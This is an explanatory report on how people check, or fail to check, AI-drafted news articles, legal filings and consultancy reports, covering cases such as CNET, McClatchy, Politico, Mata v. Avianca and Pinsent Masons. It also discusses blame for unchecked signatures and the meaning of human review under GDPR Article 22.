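In November 2022, the personal finance team at CNET, a US technology news site, began using an in-house AI tool to write short explainers. The team published 77 of them. Editor-in-chief Connie Guglielmo said that editors generated the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts before publication. According to the trade magazine B&T, she also said that an editor with expertise in the topic would review, fact-check and edit every article.

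In January 2023, the technology site Futurism reported errors in one of them, an explainer about compound interest. The article implied that a saver who deposited $10,000 at 3% interest, compounding annually, would earn $10,300 in a year. The saver would have $10,300 at the end of the year but would have earned only $300:

10,000 × 1.03 − 10,000 = 300

Gizmodo counted at least five significant inaccuracies in the article. A second example repeated the same mistake, and the correct interest there was $304.53, at 3% compounded daily. According to VICE, the article also gave the wrong monthly payment for a car loan and confused two measures of interest, APR and APY. It suggested that an account with a lower APR might beat one with a higher APY if it compounded more often, but APY already includes the effect of compounding.

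An editor could have caught the first error without a source, just by knowing that 3% of $10,000 is $300. But $10,300 is the correct total of the original $10,000 plus interest, so an editor who quickly multiplied 10,000 by 1.03 would have found the same number in the article and might have moved on.

CNET then audited all 77 articles and corrected 41 of them. Guglielmo said a small number needed substantial correction and several had minor problems, such as transposed numbers or incomplete company names. Without a similar audit of explainers written by people, nobody can say how much worse the AI articles were. When the team looked for errors, it found ones it had let through the first time. The editors did edit the drafts, but they evidently didn't reliably check the arithmetic.

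### Text that no editor read

In other cases, publishers relied on outside suppliers to do the editing. In November 2023, Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated's website had published product reviews by authors with invented names and AI-generated portraits. The magazine's publisher, Arena Group, said the reviews came from a supplier, AdVon Commerce, which had assured it that people had written and edited all of them. Two sources told Futurism that AI had produced some of the content. Arena removed the reviews and ended the partnership. In its statement, Arena said it monitored its partners but did not say whether any Sports Illustrated editor had read the reviews.

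In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list that included books that did not exist, which anyone could have discovered by searching for the titles. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance journalist, had produced the list with an AI agent without telling King Features, the syndicate that commissioned the supplement it appeared in. King Features sold the supplement to a handful of newspapers. The Sun-Times inserted it "without review from our editorial team" and did not tell readers that it came from outside the paper. King Features and the Sun-Times each had a reason to assume the text was sound, since King Features banned its freelancers from using AI and the Sun-Times was buying from an established supplier.

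Ventures Media, which publishes the Belgian editions of Elle and Marie Claire, came closest to admitting that its editing was nominal. In June 2025, the broadcaster VRT News found that the company had been crediting articles to invented journalists with AI-generated portraits. Ventures Media replaced their names with the magazines' own and added a note that its editorial team had reviewed and edited the AI content. But an executive told VRT News that the articles in this "test" were entirely AI-made and "have not been editorially reviewed". The company may have reviewed some of them later, but the two statements cannot both have been true of the same article at the same time.

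### Reporters checking a machine's version of their own story

The best-documented case of 2026 involved reporters at the Sacramento Bee, a California newspaper, who knew the story well. The paper belongs to the McClatchy chain, whose "content scaling agent" uses Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to turn published stories into new versions. TheWrap's *More Stories, More Inventory* explains that a journalist enters the web address of one or more stories, chooses up to five target audiences and sets a length of between 200 and 1,500 words. The tool can also write video scripts, bullet-point summaries and explainers worded to rank well on Google. It cut a Miami Herald story about supermarket scales from nearly 1,100 words to a 212-word summary.

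In April 2026, the Bee used the tool for an article on Eric Swalwell, who has since left Congress, and the women accusing him of sexual assault. One sentence mixed up different women's experiences. According to *Erroneous AI* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), the reporters behind the original story reviewed the new version, as McClatchy's policy required, and missed the mistake. After someone noticed it, the paper removed the sentence without publishing a correction. McClatchy said its journalists had confirmed that the article was factual. It said an editor changed the article because readers could not tell which of four anonymous witnesses a statement came from.

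The reporters' knowledge may not have helped much with this kind of error. They would probably have noticed an invented detail because it was unfamiliar, but a true detail attached to the wrong woman would have looked familiar. To catch the error, they would have had to compare the sentence with their notes, and McClatchy had given them a reason not to by telling its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts".

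CJR describes this checking as a new layer of work, in which reporters look for mistakes they would never have made themselves. It also reports that the Bee's evening roundups have mixed up days of the week. Nobody has published a count of the tool's error-free articles, so an error rate can't be calculated from these cases.

### Quotations that nobody compared with the source

Quotations are among the easiest things to check, because the exact words are either in the source or not. Yet several of the 2026 cases on Tobitt's list involve quotations or wording that came from an AI tool.

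| Where it appeared | What the AI tool produced | What the writer failed to check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, article on Canadian politics | A summary of an opposition leader's views, presented as a quotation | The speech | A correction more than two weeks later |
| New York Times, book review | Material from a Guardian review of the same book | What the tool had added to the draft | The paper stopped working with the freelancer |
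| Ars Technica, a technology site | A paraphrase of a blog post, which the reporter used as quotations | The blog post | The site fired the reporter |
| Berlingske, a Danish newspaper | Invented expert quotations, because the tool did not have the article it was meant to summarise | The earlier article | The paper suspended the journalist and removed seven paragraphs |
| Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter on journalism | Quotations drawn from AI summaries of reports | The reports | A newspaper found unverifiable quotations in 15 of 53 posts |

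These writers were experienced. The Times reporter was its Canada bureau chief, the Ars Technica reporter covered AI, and Vandermeersch had run the Irish arm of the publisher Mediahuis. The Ars Technica reporter had asked an AI tool for exact passages from a post. When the tool refused to process it, he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and a paraphrase ended up in his notes. He was working while ill.

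The Times wrote in its note on the false quotation from the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre, "The reporter should have checked the accuracy of what the AI tool returned." The other publishers' statements also focus on the writer or on broken rules and don't explain what the approving editor did. Editors have usually had good reason to trust a staff reporter's quotations, because the reporter must have heard or read the words to type them. When an AI tool supplies a quotation, the reporter may never have heard or read the original, but the article looks the same to the editor.

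### Heavy editing that misses the facts

Extensive editing can also leave false quotations in place. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes a book that went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes but still contained 26 quotations that did not hold up when checked. News articles have different schedules from books, but their editors can also improve a sentence without opening its source.

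In September 2026, Science magazine removed an article after learning that its author had impersonated the freelance journalist Caroline Williams and had apparently used AI. Its editors had needed several rounds of editing to make the submitted draft publishable. The real Williams later saw that draft and called it "dry, clunky and badly written". Science has found no specific factual errors in the article, but two of its quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories. Before publication, the editors had not established who wrote the article or where those quotations came from.

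Some publishers have published articles containing leftover AI text that any attentive reader would have noticed. In May 2026, a Telegraph article about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping contained a paragraph offering two more subheadings. In July, a Marie Claire Australia article included an explanation of why one of its phrases "lands more naturally" than another. These leftovers are stronger evidence than a wrong date that nobody read the finished page, since a careful reader can miss a wrong date. But somebody may have pasted in the text after an editor had read the article. Marie Claire Australia's publisher said that the reporter had followed its AI policy and that its staff edit everything it publishes.

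### More stories from the same newsroom

"We need more stories and we need more inventory," McClatchy's vice president of local news, Eric Nelson, told staff in March 2026, according to TheWrap. What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis* connects McClatchy's AI tool to a $34 million fall in the company's revenue. As the previous section explained, reviewers tend to check work less closely when output grows faster than the time they have to review it.

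Reporters at the Bee have responded by withholding their bylines from the tool's stories. CapRadio (2026) reports that more than 30 of the paper's 40 journalists have taken a stand on the use of AI. Their contract lets them withhold their bylines, but contracts at some other McClatchy papers do not. Kathy Vetter, the chain's chief of staff for local news, told staff that where reporters lack this right, "we're going to use their name". Readers therefore cannot assume that a reporter whose byline appears on an AI version chose to stand behind it.

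McClatchy's policy requires human review, but in contract talks the company resisted making that requirement binding. CJR's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) reports that the company returned a draft contract with a sentence crossed out that required human direction and editorial review of all AI-created content. It suggested adding "substantially", which would limit the rule to content substantially created by AI. It also declined to set a policy on correcting erroneous AI work. A union can enforce a contract but usually cannot enforce a company policy, which management may change at any time, though a company may reasonably want that flexibility. For example, Nieman Lab (2024) found that Newsweek's first AI policy required "three or more journalists" to take part when staff used AI for core journalism, but Newsweek later changed the policy.

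The most extreme output may be at Quartz, a business news site. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one person's name on 8 October 2026 and estimated the person's daily output at about 20,000 words. One person could read all of that before publication, since it would take 83 minutes at 240 words a minute. But in an eight-hour day, that would leave less than eight minutes per article to find the story, produce the draft and check it. Most of the articles rewrite other publications' stories, and one person could not compare 52 rewrites closely with their sources at this pace. However, other people may work on the articles without a byline, and Waugh inferred the heavy use of AI.

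The interviews and union statements describe the pressure well, but none gives the time an editor spends on an AI draft. They also come mostly from people in a dispute with their employer.

### The Politico arbitration

Union members at Politico, a US political news company, ratified a contract in 2024 that required 60 days' notice and bargaining before the company introduced AI tools that would materially affect jobs. The contract also required human oversight of AI in newsgathering.

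Politico published AI-generated live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations*, one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. A second tool, Report Builder, wrote policy reports for paying subscribers. The union said it had described Roe v. Wade as still law, three years after the Supreme Court overturned it, and had invented lobbying causes for groups that did not exist.

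*Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) relays Nieman Lab's report on the hearing, where Politico's management argued that its normal editorial standards did not apply to its AI experiments. Techdirt quotes the deputy editor-in-chief's argument that Report Builder sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. This argument treats the lack of editing as a reason the output didn't need editing. It has some force if the software writes each report on request, because an editor can't review a report before it exists. But the reports carried Politico's brand and cited its journalists' work, so subscribers had reason to expect its usual standards.

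The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico had posted the summaries prominently without human editing and did not correct their errors, and that Report Builder's reports had received no editorial review. He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". This is the union's account, but Ponsford (2025), in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, quotes the chief executive and the global editor-in-chief saying that they respected the decision. Politico later agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

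Unlike most of the publishers on Tobitt's list, Politico did not claim that an editor had checked the text, so the dispute was about whether anyone had to check it. The arbitrator's decision depended on a clause in the contract, so a newsroom without a similar clause could not rely on it.

### How much AI text US newspapers publish

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how often newspapers publish AI text. The researchers collected about 186,000 articles that 1,528 US newspapers had published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025, and ran each one through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, meaning some passages looked human and others did not.

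Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The typical small paper with a known circulation had about 3% of its articles flagged, but a minority had very high shares. The circulation figures mostly date from 2019 and cover about half of the newspapers, including only 24 large ones. The rate also varied by subject, from 4.3% for war and conflict to 27.7% for weather. Weather reports follow a template, so a high share there is less worrying than it would be in court reporting.

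Russell and colleagues also looked for disclosure in 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 12 had a public policy allowing AI, two had one prohibiting it, and 186 had none that the researchers could find. Disclosure does not show that an article was edited, and readers cannot check a note that claims it was. For example, Tobitt (2025), in *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated*, quotes a weather story whose closing note said that staff had "reviewed and edited" the AI draft.

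The most quoted result is that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain a hallucinated claim, meaning a fluent statement that is false or unfaithful to its source. The researchers checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written, and found at least one such claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. The 8.2 figure also appears in the version published in the proceedings of the ACL computational linguistics conference (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2026).

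The human group had so few errors that the ratio is uncertain, and a standard calculation gives a range of roughly 3 to 20. The paper does not describe hiding Pangram's labels from the people who checked the articles, so they may have looked harder at articles they believed were AI-generated. It does not describe matching the two groups by topic or newspaper either. If AI articles come more often from newspapers with few editors, that may explain some of the gap. The comparison also leaves out mixed articles, in which a person probably did more of the writing.

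Even so, a gap between 41% and 5% is hard to explain by these problems alone. One flagged article about a newspaper's own history said that the paper printed five days a week, when it printed twice a week. Any staff member who read that sentence carefully would have known it was wrong. If the two error rates held for the whole collection, about 4,000 of the roughly 9,800 AI-generated articles would contain a hallucinated claim, as would about 8,500 of the 169,000 human-written ones. Leaving out articles of mixed authorship, AI would have written about 5% of the articles but about a third of those with such errors.

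### What an AI detector can and cannot show

Pangram splits an article into segments and estimates from the wording how likely it is that AI wrote each one. These estimates don't show whether an editor checked the facts. If an editor verifies every fact in an AI draft but changes few words, the text still looks AI-generated. Rewriting every sentence without opening a source may make the text look human while leaving its errors in place.

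| How the newsroom made the article | Did anyone check the facts? | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft, published unread | No | AI-generated |
| AI draft, every fact verified, few words changed | Yes | AI-generated |
| AI draft, prose rewritten, no source opened | No | Mixed or human-written |
| Reporter's own text with one invented quotation from an AI tool | No | Human-written |

The New York Times article with the false Poilievre quotation probably belongs in the last row. Russell and colleagues did not test quotations shorter than about 50 words, because Pangram is less reliable on short passages, and the invented quotation has 43 words.

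The labels are also a poor guide to whose ideas an article contains. In August 2026, Pangram rated a Financial Times opinion piece by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann as 79% AI. The newspaper said AI had condensed a longer draft before he submitted it. Pangram rated a Wall Street Journal column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI. He confirmed using AI but denied that it had written the whole piece, and said he had rejected some of its suggestions.

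False alarms probably do not explain the overall figure. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when almost nobody was using ChatGPT, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. That rate would produce about 190 false alarms among the 186,000 newspaper articles, of which Pangram flagged about 17,000. Formulaic local news could produce more false alarms than national opinion writing, but the rate would have to be many times higher to change the overall figure much. GPTZero, another detector, agreed with 98% of Pangram's human labels but only 78% of its AI-generated ones, so about a fifth of the AI-generated labels are open to dispute.

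Pangram Labs, which sells the detector, has a stake in the study because a finding that AI text is common and rarely disclosed helps to sell software that detects it. Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* lists four of the study's eight authors as working with the company, including a co-founder. The authors state their affiliation, warn against treating any label as proof about a particular article, and have released links to the articles so that others can repeat the analysis. The check on older articles is also hard to bias. The hand count of errors depends more on the researchers' judgement, so it would benefit most from being repeated independently.

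### When publishers do edit AI drafts

Publishers who use AI for drafting argue that it gives reporters more time for reporting. The best-documented system is at Cleveland.com, the website of the Plain Dealer newspaper. In January 2026 it hired Joshua Newman as an "AI rewrite specialist", who uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn reporters' notes into articles. According to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), Newman and the reporter who supplied the material both verify each article. They pay attention to quotations, which the newsroom has found AI is most likely to get wrong. Leila Atassi, the editor in charge, told CJR that errors come up but that none had been published.

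Several features of this system should make checking easier. The reporter knows the material, as at the Sacramento Bee, but a second person also checks the draft. Editors say they do not want more articles. Reporters write as many stories a week as before and spend the time saved on an extra day in the field. The reporter Hannah Drown used that time to interview farmers at their kitchen tables about a proposed land deal.

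AI-assisted reporters at Newsquest, a British regional publisher, also have the source in front of them while they check a draft. Press Gazette describes how they enter a press release or notes on the left of a screen and get a draft story on the right. Maher, in *Newsquest now employing 36 ‘AI-assisted reporters’*, reports that they have to check the facts and quotations in the draft. This catches differences between the story and the press release, but not errors in the press release itself.

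The evidence that these systems work comes mostly from the people who run them. Atassi spoke about a month after the rewrite desk started and could not have known about errors that nobody had noticed. In September 2026, Cleveland.com published a story under the name of Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter who was on her honeymoon and said she had not written or reviewed any of it. The site said it had added her byline in error and changed it to "Cleveland.com Express Desk", which uses AI tools. The error was in the byline, not the facts, but the byline is supposed to tell readers who checked the story. The Daily Beast also set up safeguards when it tried AI for 150-word news summaries, but an error still got through (Arana, 2026, *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*).

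Cleveland.com could estimate how many errors reach readers, because two people check each draft. Suppose that, working separately, Newman finds 20 errors in a month's drafts and the reporters find 15, including 12 that Newman also found. The reporters have then caught 60% of the errors Newman found. If they catch the same share of all errors, the drafts contained 25. Newman and the reporters found 23 between them, so about two probably reached readers. The true number would be higher if both tend to miss the same errors, as the Bee's reporters all missed the sentence that confused the women's accounts.

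## What happens when someone signs AI-drafted work without checking it?

Court filings give the clearest record of what happens between an AI draft and a signature, because a judge can order lawyers to state under oath who drafted a document and who checked it. A newspaper, by contrast, can correct an invented quotation without explaining who approved it. The usual error in these filings is a citation to a nonexistent case or a quotation that isn't in the cited source.

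### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known case began with a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. According to the Southern District of New York's *Mata v Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz did all the substantive legal work but could not practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, filed the papers.

Under the federal court rules, a lawyer's signature certifies a reasonable inquiry into the law. At the hearing, Judge Kevin Castel asked LoDuca, "Did you read any of the cases?" and LoDuca, who had relied on Schwartz, answered "No" (Inner City Press, 2023). ChatGPT had supplied seven cases that neither the court nor Avianca's lawyers could find. When Castel ordered the lawyers to produce them, Schwartz asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases it had cited and submitted the result. In June 2023 the Southern District of New York imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 and made the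 lawyers write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

The leading English ruling, the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), covers two cases. In one, Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, drafted and signed a homeless man's claim against a London council. She cited five cases that did not exist and wrote that the council had to house the man while it reviewed his case, although the statute only permits this.

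Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had hired Forey, did not check barristers' citations. Its staff had not imagined that a barrister would cite cases that don't exist. After the council's solicitor reported that the cases could not be found, Forey drafted a reply that referred to "cosmetic errors". The law centre's solicitor changed "me" and "I" to "we" and approved it.

A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each, and the High Court referred Forey and the solicitor to their regulators. Forey denied using AI and nobody proved otherwise, so the case is better evidence about unchecked citations than about AI. The court concluded that either she had knowingly cited fake cases or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. It decided against contempt proceedings, partly because of unanswered questions about who had trained and supervised her.

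AI was clearly used in the other case, an £89.4 million claim by Hamad Al-Haroun against a Qatari bank. Al-Haroun had researched the law himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor put the results into a witness statement without checking them. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge reading the papers.

### Sullivan & Cromwell

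In both of those failures, the lawyers had no second checker or did not use one. Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm with more than 900 lawyers, had rules requiring two checks. In April 2026 it filed an emergency motion for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, and nine days later it wrote to the judge to correct the motion.

In that letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) described its safeguards. Before lawyers can use generative AI, they must complete two training modules that teach them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual requires them to check every citation an AI program supplies. The firm also reviews legal citations separately, whether or not anyone has used AI. For this motion, someone did not follow the AI policy, and the citation review missed the errors. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them.

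The corrections run to three pages. Some citations were to real cases but gave the wrong volume, page or year, and some quotations did not appear in the cases cited. The firm attributed some of the errors wholly or partly to people, so its citation review missed ordinary human mistakes as well as invented quotations. This suggests the review was weak in general, at least on an urgent filing.

Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner, took responsibility without naming the drafter or, as Insurance Journal (2026) notes, the AI program. Lat, in *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?*, assumes that an associate made the mistake and praises Dietderich for not blaming anyone else. But his silence means that outsiders cannot tell whether the citation reviewers skipped the motion, skimmed it or ran out of time. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All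 These* (2026) argues that reviewers take "a slightly lighter red pen" to machine-written text. That is plausible, but the firm's account does not confirm it.

### Pinsent Masons

More is known about the failure at the British firm Pinsent Masons, because Judge Mullen ordered witness statements and the firm handed over 59 pages of a junior solicitor's exchanges with an AI tool it was piloting. The judge used this evidence to reconstruct the failure almost minute by minute in the High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026).

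The firm had applied to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to a colleague. On 20 March 2026 the court asked what power it had to release the outgoing practitioner from liability in the liquidations. The junior, whom the ruling calls Lawyer A, asked the AI tool the same question and then asked for the exact words of rule 12.37(5). The tool invented a rule and advised checking the wording on the government's legislation website before citing it to the court.

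Lawyer A emailed the invented rule to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The senior associate had once looked for such a power and found none, but thought Lawyer A had found something she had missed. She did not look up the rule.

On 30 March Lawyer A sent her and the supervising partner a draft letter to the court.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly after noon | Lawyer A sends the draft |
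| 1.10 pm | The partner, who has taken the quotation at face value, replies that it looks "good to go" |
| 2.10 pm | The senior associate approves it after a cursory read, because the partner has already checked it |
| 2.27 pm | Lawyer A asks the tool again for the rule's exact wording |
| 2.42 pm | The tool, having failed to retrieve the rule, again produces advice to look it up, which should take a few minutes |
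| 2.51 pm | Lawyer A sends the letter with the quotation marks removed and the invented rule still in it |

Judge Mullen was surprised to learn of a power he had never come across. He looked up the rule and found that it dealt with who may apply. When the court asked for an explanation, Lawyer A pasted the real rule into the AI tool. The output included a recommendation to admit frankly that the wording did not exist, but Lawyer A asked the tool for something else.

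The senior associate believed the wording was Lawyer A's own summary of several provisions, so she told Lawyer A to explain that it was a conclusion "drawn from X Y and Z". Lawyer A pasted her message into the tool, which filled in provisions for X, Y and Z, so the second letter gave the court reasoning that nobody had used to reach that conclusion.

The firm's policy required staff to fact-check all AI output and supervisors to check AI-assisted client work in the usual way. The two supervisors did not know that Lawyer A had used AI, and the senior associate did not know that AI tools invent sources. But they had a duty to supervise however Lawyer A had done the research, and either of them could have found the error by opening the rule. The senior associate relied on the partner, who relied on Lawyer A, so both approved the work without checking it.

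The firm reported itself to the solicitors' regulator and paid its clients' extra costs. Judge Mullen publicly criticised the firm and both supervisors but did not start contempt proceedings. He wrote that an honest answer to the court's second question might have ended the matter.

### The duty to check

English lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the official legislation database, before relying on them. The High Court held in Ayinde that the same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible for their use of a trainee's work. Under their conduct rules, solicitors remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf.

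The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, is more flexible and lets lawyers match their checking to the task. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the opinion also lets the level of checking depend on the tool and requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI use. But courts have given lawyers little room to check citations less because a tool is reliable. In April 2026 a federal appeals court warned that even tools from trusted legal suppliers still carry risk. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that look up documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Newer systems probably do better, but opening a cited case to check it takes little time.

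Delegating the drafting doesn't remove the duty either. In Reddy v. Saroya, a contractor drafted the filing that contained AI-generated citations. Alberta's Court of Appeal held that the lawyer "bears ultimate responsibility", according to Wilbur (2026) in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*.

### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It listed 206 cases in July 2025, according to NPR (2025), and 2,184 on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill. Of these, 1,492 were in the United States.

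Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. About a fifth of the 587 (116) record a professional sanction. Where the database gives a sum of money, the median is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000. Vaquill gains from lawyers' worries about citations, but anyone can download the data and repeat the count.

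With a few exceptions, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out hallucinations that nobody noticed, and probably many that lawyers withdrew before a judge commented on them. It also leaves out contracts, private advice and other documents that never reach a court, as well as AI-drafted briefs that cite real cases but omit an important one.

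The database also doesn't count AI-assisted filings without errors, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. A rising total may mean that lawyers use AI more, check it less or face more suspicious judges. In all the cases above, someone outside the signer's firm found the fault, and usually an opponent had reason to look. Judge Mullen pointed out that Pinsent Masons' application had no opponent, which left the court especially exposed.

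A lawyer who cites a fake case may still win. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes Charlotin as saying that some do because "they were right on the merits". In one case in the article, the judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on AI, but still granted part of the motion.

Lawyers' conduct after someone spots the error often affects the penalty. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. The judges wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the filing.

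### Deloitte's refund

Cases involving consultants are less well documented because consultants have no judge to question them. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report on the computer system used to help penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. In 2025 Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, found that the published report cited works that did not exist. He immediately recognised one as false because it credited a law professor he knew of with a book outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

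The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte had confirmed that some references were wrong and would repay the final instalment of its fee. A corrected version of the report disclosed the use of a generative AI tool. Deloitte did not say publicly which step of its review had missed the errors, so we cannot trace the case from draft to approval as we can with the Pinsent Masons letter. The department also had a chance to look up the references before it published the report.

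The department said that the report's recommendations had not changed. Forey's lawyers offered a similar defence in Ayinde, comparing a wrong citation to a wrong label on a tin that contains the right product. The High Court replied that this "entirely misses the point". Readers use references to check findings. If they can't find the source, they have to trust the author or redo the research, even when the finding is correct.

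### Is the signer there to take the blame?

Some critics argue that employers keep a person in an automated process mainly so that someone can be held responsible when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

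One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light showed that the system had signaled a valve to close, but not whether the valve had closed. It was stuck open, and early accounts blamed the operators, who had no direct indication of its position. In Elish's view, complicated systems can lead to operators being blamed this way without anyone intending it.

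The writer Cory Doctorow uses the term "reverse centaur" for a person who assists a machine and works at its pace, whereas a centaur is a person whom a machine assists. His example is a hospital that dismisses most of its radiologists and has the remaining one approve AI readings faster than anyone could check them. In his account, the radiologist's signature serves to make the AI's mistakes the radiologist's fault.

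Both arguments depend on whether the signer could have found the error and stopped the document. The court cases and two newsroom examples from the previous section differ on this point.

| Person | Could they find the error? | Could they stop the document? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner and senior associate at Pinsent Masons | Yes, on a free website | Yes | Public criticism and a report to the regulator |
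| LoDuca in Mata | Yes, by looking for the cases | Yes | A share of the $5,000 penalty |
| Local lawyer in a Delaware case | Perhaps, but the filing arrived at the last minute | Formally, yes | A finding of misconduct but no fine |
| Paralegal at Haringey Law Centre | She asked for copies of the cases and never got them | No | The High Court found her blameless |
| McClatchy reporters without a contractual right to withhold bylines | Often, since they knew the original story | No | Their names go on the AI versions anyway |
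| Cleveland.com reporter on her honeymoon | No | No | The site removed her byline |

LoDuca and the Pinsent Masons supervisors had the authority to hold the document back, and looking up a rule or a case would have taken minutes, so they were not moral crumple zones. Clients and courts rely on a lawyer's signature because the lawyer can check the work and hold it back. Blame did not fall on the most junior person either, since Pinsent Masons kept Lawyer A's name out of its evidence and Dietderich signed his apology alone.

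The Delaware case is closer to Elish's description. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge found three lawyers in breach of conduct rules over AI-generated authorities but penalised only two, with a $3,000 sanction. The third took responsibility although the filing had reached him at the last minute. The judge evidently gave weight to how little time he had, but an employer or an angry client might not.

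One part of Elish's argument does fit the lawyers' cases. No court in these cases penalised the supplier of the AI tool. In about four in five of the American entries involving lawyers (466 of 587), Charlotin's database lists the tool only as implied or unidentified. Readers of those decisions learn which lawyer failed but usually not which product invented the case. However, the tool at Pinsent Masons repeatedly generated advice to check the rule, so a supplier could fairly argue that the lawyer had been warned.

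Doctorow's argument applies better to people who must approve work faster than they can check it. The breast radiologists in the hospital study, for example, had little time for each patient but were still liable. Hospitals have not dismissed radiologists on the scale of Doctorow's example, but even without dismissals, a person can be a reverse centaur if the workload leaves no time to disagree. McClatchy's reporters may have known enough to check a story but lacked the power to keep their names off it. It is much harder to show whether any employer intends these people to take the blame than whether they could have prevented the error.

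Court cases also provide little information about workers who cannot afford lawyers or whose employers settle complaints privately. Even in a law office, a person with little power is easy to blame. Vaquill describes a 2023 Colorado case in which a disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer who had filed fake citations and falsely blamed an intern. The Haringey paralegal had sent the dismissive email to the council, so the first judge had reason to think she had written it. She was cleared only after the client waived confidentiality and the High Court could read messages showing that the barrister had drafted the email and the solicitor had told her to send it.

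## When does human review count as meaningful oversight?

Judges usually examine a signer's review only after an error has got through. EU and UK data protection law can require an organisation to show that a person took a real part in a decision even when nobody has found an error. This involvement matters because the organisation has extra duties when software makes a decision alone.

### What the law asks

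Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), an organisation may take such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, put their own case and contest the decision.

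An organisation is still subject to Article 22 if an employee just clicks "approve" on every result. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that organisations cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "just a token gesture". Both passages appear in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft on how to apply the requirement.

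In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 of the GDPR in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. The agency that produced the score then has to comply with Article 22 too, even if a bank employee formally refuses the loan. The court did not define "draws strongly" as a percentage. It is also unclear whether the ruling would cover an AI-written summary, which gives the reader facts to weigh, though a summary that ends with a recommendation to refuse comes closer to a score.

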